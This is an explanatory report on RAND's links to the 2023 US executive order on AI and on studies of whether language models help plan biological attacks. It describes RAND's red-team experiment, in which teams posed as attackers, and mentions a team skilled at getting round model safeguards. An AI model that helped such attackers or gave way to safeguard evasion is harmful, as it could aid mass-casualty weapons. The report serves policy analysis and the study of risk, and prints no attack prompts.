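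It is also unclear whether the order helped Anthropic. The reporting rules applied to developers of the very largest models, and Anthropic expected to be one of them. Companies training smaller general-purpose models were exempt. Cruz believed the order would protect established companies, and regulation can do that when newcomers cannot afford to comply. A licensing system might have had this effect, but the order left out the power to block models, which Alstott had asked for, and a reporting requirement is a much lower barrier.

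Cruz missed one of the more direct connections. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the October 2023 gift. Muehlhauser was a director of Anthropic until 2024, when he stepped down to concentrate on his work at the foundation. He was probably already a director when he recommended the gift. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* does not give the date Muehlhauser joined, but in it Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thanked him for guiding the company through "our first phase of growth". No public evidence shows that he discussed the order with RAND.

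Matheny himself had a tie to Anthropic as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and says their task is to make sure the company balances its stockholders' interests against the public's. Anthropic published this on 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified.

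In his letter, Cruz treated Matheny as a current trustee, but Matheny had left in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, in the words of an Anthropic statement quoted in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). The error does not invalidate Cruz's point, because Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order. The trustee arrangement was meant to keep him from profiting if Anthropic did well, but it still gave him a formal role at a company that the order was likely to regulate, while his own staff were advising on the order.

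Cruz's last link was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, and Cruz wrote that Matheny sat on its board. The Washington Examiner quoted other letters from that year in which Cruz raised "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows in government were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

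Think tanks exist to advise the government, and agencies that lack AI specialists have to find them elsewhere. In this part of his case, Cruz showed that a channel for influence existed, but he did not name a Horizon fellow who had worked on the order or give an example of anyone using the channel to change the text.

### Where biology comes in

Neither Cruz nor the Examiner's reporters mentioned the Meselson Center. Alstott, the only person Cruz named in his account of the drafting, ran TASP. Cruz did not name the "other RAND personnel", who could have included someone from the Meselson Center. Open Philanthropy did not list the centre among the uses of the October 2023 gift, and its $14 million for biosecurity was separate from the $16 million that Cruz counted.

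The claim that RAND worked on section 4 does not show which provisions it wrote, since the section covers critical infrastructure, AI-generated content and federal data as well as AI reporting and biology. Cruz objected mainly to the reporting rules, which he saw as a way to control speech. Much of his letter was about misinformation, including research on it by the RAND division that runs the DHS centre. He raised biology only indirectly, through the claim that the order had adopted all of Alstott's recommendations, two of which concerned gene synthesis.

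The conflict-of-interest argument is also weakest for those two. Anthropic does not sell synthetic DNA, so an investor in the company had no obvious way to make money from screening rules.

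## RAND's research and its use by the Department of Homeland Security

In a RAND experiment, researchers played the role of terrorists planning biological attacks, some with help from a language model and some with only the internet. Alstott would not discuss the interim results with senators. RAND published preliminary findings on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, and the full results the following January.

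RAND credits the January report to its Acquisition and Technology Policy Program, not the Meselson Center. In the acknowledgements, Mouton and colleagues thanked Alstott, as director of TASP, for overseeing the portfolio that included the study, and Matheny for emphasising the importance of RAND's work on AI and biological risks. Gifts and RAND's operating income paid for the report, and no agency commissioned it.

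### The red-team experiment

Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each specifying an attacker's aims, target and resources. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models, which the researchers called LLM A and LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Most participants came from RAND and the rest from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

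Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave each plan a provisional score, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored it again. The main measure, "viability", was the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores. This penalises lopsided plans, so one with scores of 9 and 1 gets a 3 instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

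| Access | Teams | Mean viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

Teams with a language model did slightly worse on average than teams without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. The experts did not rate any plan as satisfactory.

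With only twelve teams, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that they could detect a change of about one point, a full grade on their scale, and would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a change of 0.22 points. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a model that improved plans by half a point.

Differences between people also seemed to matter more than access to a model. Three extra teams worked on one of the scenarios with model access. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all fifteen teams. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting round models' safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24. The researchers attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. Its score is less reliable because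 only four experts marked the plan and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The experiment tested two commercial models from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards in place, which complicates the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web, while LLM B answered more freely but its users had to check its answers. The researchers did not test models without safeguards or models with extra training in biology, and they assessed only planning, not laboratory work.

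### What officials knew in October 2023

On 19 September 2023, Alstott told senators that existing models could already assist in conceiving, designing and carrying out attacks that would cause pandemics, but his written statement cites no evidence for this. RAND's teams were still at work then, as Mouton and colleagues quote from a conversation that one team had with a model three days later.

Alstott's statement and the January result can both be true, because a model can assist an attacker without providing uplift. But the case for regulating models depends on uplift, and the experiment did not support him on that point. The researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available that summer. RAND deserves some credit for publishing a result that undercut testimony by the person who oversaw the research.

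Officials did not have that conclusion when Biden signed the order. They could have read the preliminary report, which RAND promoted to policymakers in its newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). But in the abstract, copied in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the researchers said only that AI could generate concerning text. They left its practical effect to future research.

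Most of the other public evidence came from experts questioning models. In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that his company had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity specialists. He called it a medium-term risk, perhaps a few years away, according to *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023). His claim was more cautious than the one Alstott made two months later.

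Rocco Casagrande, the founder of Gryphon Scientific, also told the Senate about tests by his staff. One staff member, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus with pandemic potential, found that a model could troubleshoot common problems at a postdoctoral level. It is unclear whether officials knew of this before the order.

Gryphon's specialists thought a model's answers were impressive, but an experiment Gryphon took part in found that models did not improve people's plans. The two findings are compatible because an expert who questions a model learns only what it can explain. Learning whether the explanation makes a difference requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

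Biden's order treated the potential for misuse as an open question, directing DHS to "evaluate the potential" and commissioning a separate study from the National Academies. Officials may also have had classified evidence or evidence from companies, but on the public record they acted on expert judgement and forecasts, before anyone had published a controlled measurement of uplift.

### The dispute over the result

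Some critics thought the January report was too reassuring. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) objected to RAND's concluding that language models did not increase the risk of an attack when its researchers had tested only planning. He also pointed to the small sample and to RAND's decision not to name the models, which kept others from comparing the results with their own.

Walsh made similar points about an OpenAI study, which concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Critics noted that the result would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had not applied a correction that raised the threshold for significance. Walsh also pointed out that companies have an interest in the outcome of such research, but independent organisations such as RAND may not get access to unreleased models.

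Others thought the evidence was too weak to justify alarm. Sara Hooker of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and her co-authors reviewed the research on chatbots and biological design tools, found it immature and often speculative, and concluded that current systems did not pose an immediate risk. The history of terrorism gives this view some support. Mouton and colleagues counted 209,706 terrorist attacks in the previous fifty years, of which only 36 used biological weapons, with a median death toll of zero.

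Walsh and Hooker largely agree that the evidence is poor, but they disagree about what governments should do while it remains so. A larger experiment would not fully resolve this, because whether to take precautions before there is proof depends partly on whether a person fears a rare attack that kills millions more than needless limits on research.

The RAND researchers had anticipated much of the criticism. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. They recommended repeating such tests with more people and more models. These caveats are a good defence of the study, but they also mean RAND could not use it to support either Alstott's claim or a confident denial of it.

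### The DHS report

The order gave DHS 180 days to produce the report. Section 4.4(a) required the department to consult experts from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academia and "third-party model evaluators". Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, headed by Mary Ellen Callahan, was responsible for the report. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced on 29 April that it had submitted the report, and released the 24-page text in June.

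Callahan described the findings on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024). Her office expected AI to lower the barriers for everyone, "good guys or malign actors", but found that it had not yet made chemical or biological threats easier to create. She wanted standards in place before that changed. She said the work had left her less worried, and in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* she said that physically making a weapon "remains hard".

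The report warned that wider use of AI, combined with gaps in existing biological and chemical security rules, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). It also raised concerns about cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers and might let an attacker work without their own laboratory. But it also found that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced false information, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024).

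Most of the recommendations were about getting companies and scientists to work to common standards:

- **Safe-harbour reporting.** People who report a danger, including one they created by accident, could get protection from prosecution or lawsuits. Callahan told GZERO that this might need new regulation.
- **Evaluation before release.** Developers would follow a standard framework for testing models before release, with outside red teams, and would report hazards found afterwards.
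- **Shared standards for answers.** The government would help to write test questions and define which responses from a language model were unacceptably dangerous.
- **Limits on data and tools.** Agencies would develop criteria for keeping some sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases, and suppliers of high-risk tools would check their customers.

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* traced these proposals to commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Callahan also started from those commitments. She preferred to give developers guidance on red-teaming their own models rather than have the government do it, and she was not seeking new legal powers "in the first instance". Alstott, by contrast, had asked Congress for binding requirements.

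No public account of the report shows that DHS consulted RAND or cited its research. MeriTalk reported that Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas listed the same kinds of contributors as the order did. Callahan gave a longer list: every major developer of language models, foreign allies, trade associations, academics and "think tanks". ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also mentions think tanks, but neither Callahan nor the article names one.

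RAND would have been an obvious think tank to consult, because it had just published an experiment on the subject and runs a research centre for DHS that has done work for Callahan's office. That doesn't show that a consultation took place. Journalists could also have overlooked a citation of RAND, since they rarely report whom a government document cites in its footnotes.

The content of the DHS report does not show whether RAND influenced it either. Alstott had recommended a safe harbour, customer checks and security for model weights, and the DHS recommendations include all three in some form. But DHS had also talked to all the main developers, and could have got these ideas from them. Its finding that AI had not yet made attacks easier was closer to the result of RAND's experiment than to Alstott's testimony, but OpenAI had published a broadly similar result, so this finding need not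 have come from RAND.

The recommendations were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would look for ways to carry them out through existing White House-led groups and would add AI to its regular threat assessments.

### The National Academies report

The other biological study the order called for, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, appeared in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. It mainly examines biological design tools, which RAND had left out of its experiment. It assesses what these tools add to existing methods for three tasks and reaches a different conclusion for each.

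The tools could already design toxins, but the committee expected any resulting harm to be local. The tools had limited ability to make an existing pathogen more dangerous, because biologists lacked the data to train them well. No tool could design a virus from scratch. For all three tasks, someone would still have to make and test the design in a laboratory.

The committee's finding on viruses was soon outdated. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes worked. The researchers started from a known virus, and designing one that infects people is harder. But the committee had not expected suitable training data to exist yet.

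The committee had allowed for surprises by recommending an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies decide in advance which developments should prompt a new risk assessment. For example, if researchers compile data linking viral sequences to disease severity, the government would test whether models can use the data to design more harmful viruses. Like a compute threshold, the strategy sets a trigger in advance, but the trigger is biological data or a demonstrated ability instead of the amount of computation.

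The committee's summary built on the National Academies' own 2018 framework for judging biological risks and did not mention RAND. Alstott had described a lone actor with a chatbot, while the committee was more concerned with what specialised tools might do once better data became available.

### How RAND's assessment changed

By 2025, RAND was publishing much stronger claims about language models. RAND staff and Johns Hopkins researchers had already urged governments, in a joint commentary titled *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, to decide more quickly which dangers to test for. Brent and McKelvey (2025) then argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models already increased the risk. They posted a first version in June 2025, before the merger, and RAND CAST published the final version late that year.

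Brent and McKelvey thought that safety assessments underestimated the risk because they gave too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly learn only in the laboratory. They pointed to people without formal training who had completed difficult technical projects, and argued that written instructions could convey much more of the work than sceptics believed. They examined models' answers and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

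RAND had changed the test as well as the models, so this result does not necessarily reverse the one from January 2024. Mouton and colleagues compared what people produced with and without a model, while Brent and McKelvey judged the quality of the models' guidance, with no comparison group using the internet. Their paper is good evidence that models had become more knowledgeable, but weaker evidence of uplift, because it does not show that a novice could follow the guidance or would have failed without it.

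Two trials from outside RAND, published in early 2026, addressed that gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The language model users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin.

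The other trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on problems they could solve at a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Together, the trials suggest that by 2025 models helped novices a lot with knowledge and much less with laboratory work, which is roughly the distinction Brent and McKelvey's critics would make. But both trials used models that are well out of date, and Nevo's 2026 account of models operating remote laboratories suggests that the physical barrier is weakening too.

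To study the risk from specialised tools, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced the Global Risk Index, the survey that put 13 advanced tools in its highest category of concern, "Red". In *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) called for structured monitoring of such tools. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes RAND Europe's follow-up project.

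A red rating is a judgement about what a tool can do and how someone might misuse it, so it does not conflict with the National Academies' finding that making the designs remained difficult. It also gives little information about who could operate the tool. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* by testing seven AI agents. The agents could manage the first steps of using such tools, which might reduce the expertise a person needs, but the researchers called for further tests of whether agents could produce designs. CAST's Steph Guerra was a co-author.

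Guerra also led CAST's August 2026 report on safeguards. It takes a defence-in-depth approach, which assumes that any one safeguard may fail, so the policy depends less on settling how much uplift a chatbot gives. CAST's researchers do not all describe the present danger in the same way. Guerra thought most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, a more measured view than Brent and McKelvey's.

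No federal agency appears to have publicly credited the 2025 paper, the Global Risk Index or the August 2026 report for a particular decision. The Meselson Center is not named as the producer of these three works or of the 2024 experiment.
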